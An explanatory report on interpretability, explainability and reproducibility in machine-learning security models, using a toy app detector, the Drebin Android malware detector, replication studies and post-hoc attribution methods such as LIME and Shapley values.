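# Interpretability, Explainability and Reproducibility in Machine-Learning Security Models

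## The three problems and how they are defined

People look for interpretability, explainability and reproducibility in a machine-learning model before they rely on its output. Interpretability is how well a person can examine the model itself and follow how it turns input into output. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable reason for an output, whether or not anyone can read the model. Reproducibility is the ability to get consistent results when repeating the work with the same data, code and conditions.

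Interpretability, explainability and reproducibility are concerns wherever machine learning is used for security. Models are used to detect malicious programs, network attacks, vulnerable code and disallowed requests to online services. In this report, a "security model" is any machine-learning model whose output decides such a question or informs the person who decides it. People who want models they can trust often conflate the three properties, and a vendor who has supplied one can seem to have supplied them all. A very small detector is enough to show how they differ.

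### A detector with three features

Suppose a company checks phone apps before its staff may install them. Its detector, invented for this example and far smaller than any in use, receives three yes-or-no facts about each app: whether it asks for permission to send SMS messages, whether it contacts an unknown host (a server not on any list of familiar ones), and whether it contains an app-store address. Engineers call such measurable properties features. The detector uses only these three features, so it treats two apps that match on all of them the same way, even if one is a torch app and the other is spyware.

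From the features the detector computes a score:

score = 2.0 (asks for SMS permission) + 1.5 (contacts an unknown host) − 1.0 (contains an app-store address) − 1.8

Each bracket equals 1 if the fact holds and 0 otherwise. The detector flags any app with a positive score. An app with all three features scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 1.8 = 0.7, so the detector flags it.

The numbers attached to the features are called weights. To set them, a developer gathered a sample of apps that experts had already labelled harmful or harmless, and a training program adjusted the weights until the scores separated the two groups as well as possible.

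The threshold is the cut-off between "flag" and "pass", zero in this case. Flagging a harmless app is a false alarm (a false positive), and passing a harmful one is a missed attack (a false negative). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a threshold of 1.0, the app above would pass, and so would some harmful apps that the detector now catches. Developers often pick the threshold to hit a target rate of false alarms. Even a low rate can mean a lot of work. At 1 percent, a company that checks 20,000 harmless apps gets 200 false alarms.

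### Reading the model

This rule seems clearly interpretable because anyone who can add can read it, but it is harder to say exactly what makes it interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word for several different ideas, often without defining it, and he divided model transparency into three kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and sorts models by his three kinds.

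The strictest kind is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The three-feature detector is easily simulatable because it is small. Lipton insists that size matters more than type. A linear model (one that adds up weighted features, as the detector does) with thousands of weights is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree. A person might also manage to follow one path through a tree without grasping the whole, since a tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path can have about a million endpoints. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

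Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. For example, the weight 2.0 is how much a request for SMS permission counts towards a flag. The features must also mean something to the reader. If they were renamed f1, f2 and f3, the sum would be just as easy to calculate, but nobody could tell which properties of an app led to a flag.

Lipton also warns against taking weights at face value. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the −1.0 for an app-store address may reflect something real about harmless apps, or the developer may have collected all the harmless apps from one store that writes its address into everything it distributes. In that case, the weight reflects where the apps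 came from. A feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task is called a shortcut. A reader can see the −1.0 and question it, but can't tell from the rule alone whether it is a shortcut.

Lipton's remaining kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep networks. For the detector, the guarantee means that training on the same sample of apps produces the same four numbers, though a different sample may produce different ones.

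Some writers treat the three kinds as nested. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can work out every output of the detector with features f1, f2 and f3 without knowing what any part of it means.

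### Giving a reason for the output

Most people who encounter a security model never see its weights, only a message about its output. The company's staff, for example, might read "flagged because it asks for SMS permission". This is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Other forms include a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output, and a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex one.

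The message is easy to understand but incomplete, because it does not mention the unknown host. Without that host, the same app would have scored −0.8 and passed, even with the SMS permission.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the difference between models people can read from the start and black boxes that come with explanations attached matters a great deal. She defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. By this definition, the three-feature detector would become a black box if a vendor hid the formula. Her central argument is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Every explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. For example, an explanation that agrees with the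 model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user generally cannot know where the errors are.

The SMS message can be tested this way by treating it as a rule, "flag every app that asks for SMS permission", and comparing the rule with the detector. Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, and the rule agrees with the detector on seven. The exception is apps with SMS permission and an app-store address but no unknown host, which the rule flags and the detector passes. How serious this error is depends on how many such apps there are.

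Rudin argues that even full agreement between a model and its imitation would not be enough, because the imitation can produce the same outputs in a different way. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict rearrest, and the simple model depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS itself may not use race, since age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern. If so, the simple model lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually used.

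Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong seems strongest for explanations of a whole model. A statement about a single decision can be true without describing all of it. For example, "This app would have passed if it had not contacted an unknown host" is exactly right, though it leaves out most of the model's formula. But someone given a partial reason usually cannot tell how much it leaves out, so Rudin's worry still applies. She also objects on practical grounds that anyone who suspects a fault has to troubleshoot two models, the black box and its explainer.

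The usual reason for accepting a black box is accuracy, but Lipton and Rudin disagree about this. Lipton sees an advantage in post-hoc methods because they leave predictive performance intact, and he notes that people also explain their own decisions after the fact. He cautions, though, that developers may end up optimising for explanations that are plausible but misleading. Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. On data with naturally meaningful features, she finds little difference in performance between simple and complex methods. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and interpretable results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. Lipton, however, argues that linear models often reach comparable performance only with heavily engineered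 features, which makes them less decomposable.

Much therefore depends on whether a security task comes with meaningful features. App permissions look much more like the kind of data Rudin describes than the raw bytes of a program do.

### The same words in other mouths

The definitions given at the start are close to the reverse of those used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which may confuse readers. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its designed purpose. Explainability covers how the system made a decision, while interpretability covers why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. Under that usage, publishing the detector's four numbers serves explainability,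 and telling an employee why the detector blocked an app serves interpretability.

Like NIST, *Model explainability, interpretability, and reproducibility*, a documentation page from the data-platform vendor Cloudera, ties explainability to a model's internal mechanics. By contrast, *NEWRON* (2021) summarises the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues as treating interpretability as a passive feature of a model (a person can understand how it works) and explainability as an active one (whatever someone does to make its workings clear).

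ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025), a technical specification with both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title, does not distinguish between the two. It acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella term for everything that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, noting that some circles call this interpretability. ISO declines to separate the terms because regulators use one or the other to label their requirements, and it wants its guidance to apply to both.

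The ISO specification does preserve the distinction between interpretability and explainability by defining *intrinsic* interpretability, a property of models that hold their criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. It adds that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify. ISO also separates a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for choosing the decision whether or not they affected it. "The app contacts an unknown host" is part of the detector's rationale. "A security firm has found a virus in this app" would justify a flag, but the detector did not use that information. ISO counts both as explanations once someone has put them into understandable form, so a valid explanation under its definition can be unrelated to how the model reached its output. It also allows an explanation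 for end users to put comprehension ahead of faithfulness.

In an earlier report on four principles for explainable AI, NIST (2021) treated these separately. One principle requires explanations that users can understand, and another requires explanations that correctly reflect the system's process.

This report uses "interpretability" for a property of the model and "explainability" for the reasons that people are given, roughly following Rudin and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The choice is partly arbitrary, but using separate words instead of one umbrella term makes it harder to pass off reading a message about a model as inspecting the model itself. Someone who has to act on a security model's output needs to know which of these a person has done. Other documents may define the terms differently, so it is safest to check their definitions before comparing claims.

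### Getting the result again

Reproducibility has a vocabulary problem of its own. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a study that the US Congress called for, separates three ideas:

- Reproducibility is obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis.
- Replicability is obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question, each with its own data.
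- Generalizability is the extent to which a study's results apply in other contexts or populations.

The detector's developer publishes the research artifact (the code, the data and the trained model) so that others can reproduce the training. A second person runs the code on the same sample and gets 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 and −1.8, which reproduces the result. In many cases the National Academies expect exactly the same numbers, but they accept a range of variation where exact agreement is unreasonable. Small differences have ordinary causes, such as the random numbers drawn during training and the way different hardware rounds arithmetic.

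The second person gathers a new sample of the same kind of apps and trains the model again. The weights are now 1.6, 1.4 and −1.4, and the constant is still −1.8. The app with all three features scores 1.6 + 1.4 − 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.2, so it passes.

| Features present | Original score | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.8, pass | −1.8, pass |
| SMS permission | 0.2, flag | −0.2, pass |
| Unknown host | −0.3, pass | −0.4, pass |
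| App-store address | −2.8, pass | −3.2, pass |
| SMS permission and unknown host | 1.7, flag | 1.2, flag |
| SMS permission and app-store address | −0.8, pass | −1.6, pass |
| Unknown host and app-store address | −1.3, pass | −1.8, pass |
| All three | 0.7, flag | −0.2, pass |

These differences bear on replicability, not reproducibility, because the data changed. Whether the result replicated depends on what one compares. Every weight kept its sign, SMS permission still counts most, and the two versions agree on six of the eight combinations. A researcher could fairly report that the finding replicated, though the maker of the app in the last row would disagree. The National Academies ask for consistency "given the level of uncertainty inherent in the system under study", and acknowledge that science has no single standard for judging whether two results match.

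The question of generalizability would arise if the company used the detector on apps from another country or on apps written two years later. NIST uses the word a little differently, for a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. Generalizing is harder in security than in most fields because, as Lipton notes, the environment may be actively adversarial. Spyware that asks for SMS permission and contacts an unknown host scores 1.7 on the original detector and 1.2 on the retrained one. The attacker can easily paste in an app-store address. The original detector still flags the app, with a score of 0.7, but the retrained one does not.

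A reproducible result can also be wrong. The National Academies note that an undetected error in the code produces the same erroneous result every time. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, cite work showing that for three decades malware detection studies adjusted for a target false-alarm rate in a way that leaked information between training and testing. Another team could have reproduced such a study exactly and repeated the error.

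Researchers have swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" more than once. In the early 1990s, researchers who processed seismic recordings began to call a study reproducible if it came with complete data and code. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) reversed the terms, using "replicability" for reusing the original materials and "reproducibility" for starting from scratch. The National Academies say this contradicts established usage in computational science. Raff and colleagues also start from the ACM's guidelines, but they use the words in the older sense. They sorted 101 papers that presented themselves as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found eight different topics. Only 16.8 percent of the papers were mainly about whether a different team can obtain the results from the original code and data, while 19.8 percent dealt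 with how to choose between competing models.

Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) reviewed the terms in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* and found that most of the literature follows the National Academies' definitions, which is a good reason to do the same here. They also count a result as replicated when someone reaches it with a different experimental setup. This report adopts that slightly wider sense, so "replicability" means consistent results on the same question with newly collected data or a different method.

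There is one more thing that people call reproducibility, and it is different from all of these. Cloudera defines the word as the ability to reproduce a model's output consistently for the same inputs. Output repeatability is a better name: the same deployed system gives the same output for the same input. Metrologists, who study measurement, have a similar notion of repeatability, where one operator measures the same thing again with the same equipment, under constant conditions and close in time. (Raff and colleagues use "repeatability" for something else again, authors obtaining their own results a second time.)

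The three-feature detector has perfect output repeatability because it gives the same app a score of 0.7 every time. This remains true even if the developer has lost the training sample and nobody can ever derive the weights again. Conversely, a vendor may document every training run so well that anyone with the data could reproduce it, and still replace the model overnight under the same product name. A customer who submits the same app on both days would then see it blocked with a score of 0.7 on Monday and passed with a score of −0.2 on Tuesday. So a vendor who calls a detector "reproducible" may mean only that it gives the same app the same score from one minute to the next. That consistency is useful, but it doesn't support the vendor's advertised detection rate.

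### What each failure costs

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts high-stakes decisions with the tasks machine learning was essentially developed for, such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements. It argues that when the stakes are high, even one false positive or false negative could be too many.

Suppose its doctors receive urgent calls through an app that sends SMS messages and contains the address of its own app-store page. The detector has always scored the app at −0.8 and allowed it. Then the supplier moves the service to a new server that isn't on any list. The score rises to 0.7, and the detector blocks the app on every phone in the building.

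The message reads "flagged because it asks for SMS permission". Staff will look in the wrong place if they believe it, since the app has had that permission all along. Removing the permission would lift the block, but the app could then no longer call anyone. Adding the new server to the list of known hosts would also lift the block, and the app could still make calls. A technician who has the formula can find this fix in a minute. If the model is unreadable, the hospital can try one change after another while the calls fail, or exempt the app from checking and hope that it is harmless.

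A lack of reproducibility causes problems further from the ward. The hospital presumably bought the detector on the strength of a published false-alarm rate. If nobody can recreate the test behind that figure, the hospital cannot judge whether Monday's block was a rare accident or the first of many. If the vendor retrains the model on Monday night, the app works again on Tuesday although nobody has repaired anything. An investigator can then no longer reproduce Monday's verdict unless the vendor kept the old version.

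Suppose instead that the app with the three features is spyware. The retrained detector scores it at −0.2 and lets it through. A system that explains only its alerts produces no explanation, because there was no alert. Interpretability could have helped earlier, because someone reading the weights might have noticed that an app-store address lowers the score by 1.4 and that any attacker can add one. Perfect output repeatability would make things worse, since an attacker whose app gets through once can rely on it getting through at the next hospital with the same detector.

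## A linear Android malware detector that can be read directly

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed Drebin to detect malicious Android apps on an ordinary phone and to give the user a reason whenever it flags one. It adds up weights just as the three-feature detector does, but it has about 545,000 features. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) reviewed 158 papers that propose Android malware detectors and found that 22 percent used Drebin for comparison, more than used any other tool.

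### From an app to a score

Drebin examines an app's files without running the app, which engineers call static analysis. It reads the program code and the manifest, a file in which every Android app declares what it contains and what it needs. From these it extracts eight sets of text strings:

- From the manifest, it takes the hardware the app asks for (such as the camera), the permissions it requests, the names of its components (such as screens and background services), and the system messages it listens for (such as the one Android sends after a restart).
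- From the code, it takes calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that often appear in malware (such as reading the phone's identity number), and network addresses.

Each distinct string becomes one yes-or-no feature. An app that requests the SEND_SMS permission, calls the function sendTextMessage and contains the address lebar.gicp.net gets a 1 for each of those features and a 0 for every feature it lacks. Nearly all of the 545,000 values are 0 for any one app, so Drebin stores only the features that are present.

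A linear support vector machine (SVM) then sets the weights. It treats each training app as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between malicious and benign apps. In its standard form, the training program minimises

½ Σ w_s² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

Here w_s is the weight of feature s, f(x_i) is the score of training app i, and y_i is +1 if that app is malicious and −1 if it is benign. The first sum is lower when the weights are small, which corresponds to a wide gap. The second adds a penalty for each app that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The developer chooses C, which sets how much the penalties count.

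After training, the score of an app x is simply the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

f(x) = Σ w_s, for every feature s present in x

Drebin flags the app if f(x) is greater than a threshold t. Training happens on a separate computer, and the phone only extracts the features and adds up their weights. This took 10 seconds on average on the five phones that Arp and colleagues tried.

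### From the weights to a sentence

Because the score is a sum, each feature's contribution is its weight. Drebin picks the features in the app with the largest positive weights and puts each one into a ready-made sentence, such as "App uses hardware feature camera." It also shows the user the score.

Arp and colleagues checked whether these features matched what experts already knew about several families of malware. The FakeInstaller family hides in altered copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages to services that its makers own. These are its top five features, with their weights averaged over the family:

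| Feature | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| sendSMS | The code contains a suspicious call that sends text messages | 1.12 |
| SEND_SMS | The app requests permission to send text messages | 0.84 |
| android.hardware.telephony | The app uses the phone hardware | 0.57 |
| sendTextMessage | The code calls a protected function that sends text messages | 0.52 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE | The app requests permission to read the phone's status | 0.50 |

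The sentences come from the same weights that produced the score, so every feature they mention affected the score. In this respect Drebin's explanations are better than a post-hoc explanation from a second model. However, they leave out the negative weights, which pulled the score towards "benign", and do not show how much of the score the listed features account for. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, found that malicious apps contained from four to more than a hundred features with positive weights. Five sentences may therefore cover all the evidence that an app is malicious or only a small part of it.

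The user also has to judge whether the behaviour is suspicious for that kind of app. Most of the benign apps that Drebin wrongly flagged used SMS functions and sensitive data, as FakeInstaller does. Arp and colleagues expect the explanation to help users make this judgement, since they can see that a messaging app needs to send messages and a torch app does not, but the team did not test this with users.

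### The first results

Arp and colleagues collected 131,611 apps from August 2010 to October 2012. Most came from Google Play, and the rest from Chinese and Russian app markets, malware forums and other sites. They ran ten antivirus scanners on each app and labelled it malicious if at least two flagged it. After they removed adware, 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones remained. They trained Drebin on about two thirds of the apps, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

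Drebin detected 94 percent of the malicious apps with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At those rates, it would flag about 6,460 apps across the whole dataset, and about 1,230 of them, nearly one in five, would be harmless. Arp and colleagues consider the false-alarm rate acceptable for a phone, because the average US smartphone had only 41 apps in 2012. It would be more of a burden for an app store, which has far more apps to check.

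Nine of the ten antivirus scanners detected fewer of the malicious apps than Drebin did, but their false-alarm rates were lower, at 0 to 0.3 percent. The comparison is a little odd because the scanners also supplied the labels.

### The weight on an app-store address

Two of Drebin's creators, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck, later worked on *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020), a study of how such results can mislead. The study reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences, including the Drebin paper, for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements.

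Every paper had at least three of the mistakes. The most common was sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem. It was at least partly present in 90 percent of the papers. Data snooping, which means training a model with information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73 percent. According to the shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), sampling bias was fully present in 60 percent of the papers, data snooping in 57 percent and shortcuts in 20 percent. The figure for shortcuts may be too low, since the reviewers could not always look for them in papers that did not try to explain the model's decisions. The 30 papers were chosen as examples and not at random, so the percentages are a rough guide to the field.

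*Dos and Don'ts* measures the damage in an experiment on Android malware. Many researchers take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection of millions of apps from different markets. An app picked at random from AndroZoo has about an 80 percent chance of coming from Google Play, but about 70 percent of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores this difference will collect benign apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets. Drebin's dataset has a similar bias.

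Arp, Quiring and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to the first dataset and 1,000 from Google Play to the second. They then trained a linear SVM on each dataset using Drebin's features.

The detector's recall, the share of malicious apps that it detects, fell from 0.964 with malware from Chinese markets to 0.846 with malware from Google Play. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.968 to 0.930. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because benign apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. With a second set of features, from a detector called OPSEQS, recall fell more, from 0.883 to 0.734.

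A possible reason is that the address play.google.com had one of the five largest weights towards "benign". The detector had partly learned to tell which store an app came from, as the three-feature detector may have done with its app-store address.

Noticing this shortcut required reading the weights, and the feature's recognisable name helped. Reading the weights could only raise the suspicion, so testing it required the second dataset. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop in recall, because malware on Google Play has already passed Google's own checks and may be harder to detect.

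### What a reader of the weights can miss

The store address stood out because its weight was among the largest. A shortcut spread over thousands of small weights could easily escape notice, because nobody is going to read all 545,000. The model also grew with newer data, reaching 1,486,191 features when Daoudi and colleagues retrained Drebin on apps from 2017. A person could still check a single decision by hand, since one app contains only a small fraction of those features, but could not work through the whole model, which is Lipton's objection to large linear models.

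Features that occur together cause a different problem. Suppose four features always appear in the same apps and should together add 2.0 to the score. The SVM could give one of them a weight of 2.0 and the others 0, or it could give each of them 0.5. Every app would get the same score either way. But training penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2.0² = 4 in the first case and 4 × 0.5² = 1 in the second, so the SVM divides the weight equally.

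A person who reads the list from the top may then misjudge what matters. An unrelated feature with a weight of 0.9 would rank above all four, although the behaviour behind them counts more than twice as much. The FakeInstaller table shows a similar pattern. Four of its five features concern text messages (Android adds the telephony entry automatically when an app requests SMS permissions). Together they contribute 3.05, but the largest contributes only 1.12. Real features rarely occur in exactly the same apps, and small changes in the training apps can shift weight from one feature to another.

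Some features also mean very little to a reader. The top feature for the DroidKungFu malware family, with an average weight of 2.02, is a system message named SIG_STR. A user probably learns little from the explanation "Action is triggered by SIG_STR". An expert can find out that the malware uses this message to start a hidden service, but many other features are names that a developer made up. In the four datasets that Daoudi and colleagues examined, at least 88.9 percent of the features were component names or network addresses.

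Such names are also easy to change, and an attacker who can read the weights knows which ones to change. Daoudi and colleagues took one malicious app that Drebin detected, renamed a single component, and found that Drebin no longer flagged it, though the app still worked as before.

Even a feature with a clear technical meaning can be hard to interpret. In the 2019 data, the function call getSystemService appeared in 97.7 percent of benign apps and only 17.3 percent of malicious ones. A detector that used only this call had an F1 score of 0.795 (F1 combines precision and recall, and the best possible score is 1). But in data from 2010 to 2012, the call was more common in malware, appearing in 81.6 percent of malicious apps and 72 percent of benign ones. A reader could see that the 2019 detector counts the call as evidence that an app is benign, but the call does nothing to make an app safe.

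Drebin is therefore interpretable for one app at a time, as long as the reader understands the features in that app, but the whole model is too large to follow.

### Does a readable model lose accuracy?

Rudin's argument for readable models fits Drebin fairly well. Drebin's weights can be read directly, so there is no separate explainer that might misrepresent the model. The store address was discovered because each weight belongs to a named feature. *Dos and Don'ts* also recommends testing simple models alongside complex ones, partly because simple models are easier to explain. The usual objection is that a simple model may miss more malware.

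Drebin's results give this reply some support. Arp and colleagues compared Drebin with three earlier methods that used only permissions. Those methods had far fewer features to read, but they detected only 10 to 50 percent of the malware at the same 1 percent false-alarm rate. Drebin detected more because it used far more information about each app, which also made it harder to read. Lipton's point that linear models often need heavily engineered features to compete seems right here.

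Daoudi and colleagues tried to make the list of features short again. On data like Drebin's original set, the full detector had 389,957 features and a recall of 0.933. A selection of 188 features reduced recall to 0.725, while a different selection of 296 reduced it only to 0.894. A person could read those 296 features in an afternoon, but the detector would miss 39 more of every 1,000 malicious apps. On the 2019 data, 73 features were almost as good as 1.2 million, with a recall of 0.969 against 0.974. That case was unusually easy because 78.6 percent of the malware belonged to one family. Daoudi and colleagues appear to have chosen the features by watching the test scores, which would make the short lists look somewhat better than they are.

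These comparisons include only linear models and other simple methods. To find out whether an unreadable model would do better, Tegegn and Rubin compared a version of Drebin reduced to 1,000 features with five other detectors, including two neural networks that work from an app's raw code. The main dataset contained 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023, all from Google Play so that the detectors could not exploit differences between stores. Each detector was trained on two years of apps and tested on the following two.

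F1 scores ranged from 65.1 to 93.5 percent, depending on the years. Each detector beat the others on some measure in at least one period. In this test, the less readable detectors were not consistently more accurate.

Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive detector that looks only at package names, the labels developers give to groups of code. It performed about as well as the serious detectors and sometimes better. This weakens the case for the complex models, but also for Drebin. If names alone can score this well, the test may not show which detector best recognises harmful behaviour. The naive detector is itself a linear SVM with 1,000 features, and anyone who read its weights would see at once that it should not be trusted.

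*Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* re-implements 18 detectors from 2013 to 2023, tests them on 124,000 apps, and reports accuracies above 98 percent. That figure comes from different apps and a different measure, so it doesn't contradict Tegegn and Rubin, who warn that comparing tools by their scores on different sets of apps is practically meaningless.

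### Getting Drebin's result again

Arp and colleagues offered the malicious apps and the extracted features to other researchers, which made it much easier to check their work. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons Learnt on Reproducibility in Machine Learning Based Android Malware Detection*, set out to repeat the whole experiment, starting from the apps themselves. They soon ran into gaps:

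- **The benign apps.** They received all 5,560 malicious apps, but only a list of digital fingerprints for the 123,453 benign ones. With the fingerprints they found 57,307 of the originals, about 46 percent, and they filled the gap with other apps from the same period.
- **The code.** The programs that extracted the features and trained the model were not available. Narayanan and colleagues had already rebuilt Drebin in about 1,400 lines of Python for *A Multi-view Context-aware Approach to Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization* (2017), so Daoudi and colleagues reused the extraction part and wrote the rest.
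- **The settings.** The Drebin paper does not give the value of C. They tried more than 200 values, found that anything between 0.01 and 100 made little difference, and settled on 1.

Their version had a recall of 92 percent, compared with the published 94 percent, and a slightly better overall balance between detections and false alarms. They call this a replication, not a reproduction, which fits the definitions in this report because more than half of the benign apps and much of the code were new. Although nobody could have reproduced Drebin exactly from what was available, the replication is good evidence that the published detection rate did not depend on one team's code or one collection of benign apps.

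The result also holds for newer apps when Drebin is trained and tested on apps from the same year. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, recall under this setup was 0.918 for 2017, 0.924 for 2018 and 0.974 for 2019. Daoudi and colleagues cite earlier research in which Drebin's performance dropped remarkably when it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Phone owners are in the second situation, because new malware appears after the detector has been trained.

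None of these replications rules out a shortcut. Drebin's dataset has the bias towards particular app stores that *Dos and Don'ts* describes, and a team that gathers similar data will probably get a similar bias and a similar score.

Even if a retrained Drebin matches the original's detection rate, its weights may differ. SIG_STR had an average weight of 2.02 in the original and a weight of 0.966 in one of the versions Daoudi and colleagues retrained. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the scale of the weights depends on the training settings. But a company that approved Drebin after reading its weights would have to read them again after each retraining.

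## Neural-network detectors explained after the decision

A neural network can use the same features as Drebin and still be impossible to interpret from its weights. Drebin+, an Android malware detector that Grosse and colleagues designed, passes Drebin's features through two layers of 200 units each. Every unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the features, and every unit in the second layer combines the results from the first. A request for SMS permission therefore has 200 weights in the first layer, and its effect on the output depends on what else the app contains. Unlike Drebin, which can report that a feature added 0.84 to the score, the network has no single weight that gives a feature's contribution.

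Post-hoc methods calculate an explanation after the detector has made its decision. In a feature attribution, each feature x_i has a relevance r_i, which is positive if the feature supported the decision and negative if it counted against it.

A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a network uses two features, a request for SMS permission (A) and contact with an unknown host (B), to estimate the probability that an app is harmful.

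| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.2 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

An app with both features gets 0.9, which is 0.8 more than an app with neither. Feature A alone adds 0.1, and feature B alone adds 0.2. The other 0.5 comes from the combination, and explanation methods differ in how they assign it.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, for example by switching features off at random, and runs the detector on each copy. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

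Σ π_x(x̃_i) (f(x̃_i) − g(x̃_i))²

Here f is the detector, x̃_i is the i-th altered copy, and π_x(x̃_i) sets how much that copy counts. Copies that resemble the original input usually count more. The weights of the fitted model g are the explanation. g is a surrogate for the detector near one input, whereas other methods fit a surrogate to the whole detector.

Suppose the fit counts the app with both features four times, each app with one feature twice, and the app with neither once. The best linear model then gives A a weight of 0.43 and B a weight of 0.53. If all four apps count equally, the weights are 0.35 and 0.45. Neither model matches all four outputs, because a linear model cannot represent an interaction between A and B.

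Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA specifically for security data, in which features often depend on each other, as consecutive instructions in a program do. It approximates the detector with a mixture of K linear models:

f(x) ≈ Σ π_j (β_j · x + ε_j), for j = 1 to K

Each β_j is a list of feature weights, π_j is model j's share of the mixture, and ε_j is random noise. LEMNA also penalises large differences between the weights of neighbouring features, so adjacent instructions tend to receive similar relevance.

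### Dividing the output between the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly between players who earned it together. In an explanation, the features are the players and the detector's output is the payout. The value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. This is the same as adding the features one at a time, crediting feature i with the change in output when it is added, and averaging that credit over every possible order.

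The example has only two orders. If A comes first, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.7. If B comes first, B gets 0.2 and A gets 0.6. The averages are 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, which add up to the full rise of 0.8.

A simpler approach is to remove one feature at a time and measure the change in output. Removing A lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6. Removing B lowers it to 0.2, a drop of 0.7. The two drops add up to 1.3 because both include the 0.5 that comes from the combination of A and B.

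Both accounts are correct. The Shapley values divide the rise of 0.8 between the features, while the removal figures show what would happen without each one. A technician who needs to get a blocked hospital app working again needs the removal figures. But these can also mislead. If either feature alone were enough to produce 0.9, removing just one would change nothing and both would seem irrelevant, even though their Shapley values would be 0.4 each.

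Computing exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because n features have 2ⁿ combinations. A detector with 135 features has about 4 × 10⁴⁰ combinations. SHAP, a family of methods by Lundberg and Lee, therefore usually estimates the values. One version samples combinations and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the model's coefficients approximate Shapley values.

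### Following the slope

LIME, LEMNA and this version of SHAP need only the detector's outputs. White-box methods use the network's internal weights as well. The simplest takes the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly:

r_i = ∂f/∂x_i

Applying this to the example requires outputs for values between 0 and 1. The formula f = 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.5ab gives these outputs and matches all four rows of the table. When a and b are both 1, the gradients are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, the same as the removal figures.

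Gradients can miss important features for the same reason that removal can. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, give the example of a rule that predicts network attacks:

0.9 × (1 if traffic density is above 7, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × recent attack history

Traffic density can change the output by 0.9, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Recent history is therefore the more important feature when importance is measured by the gradient.

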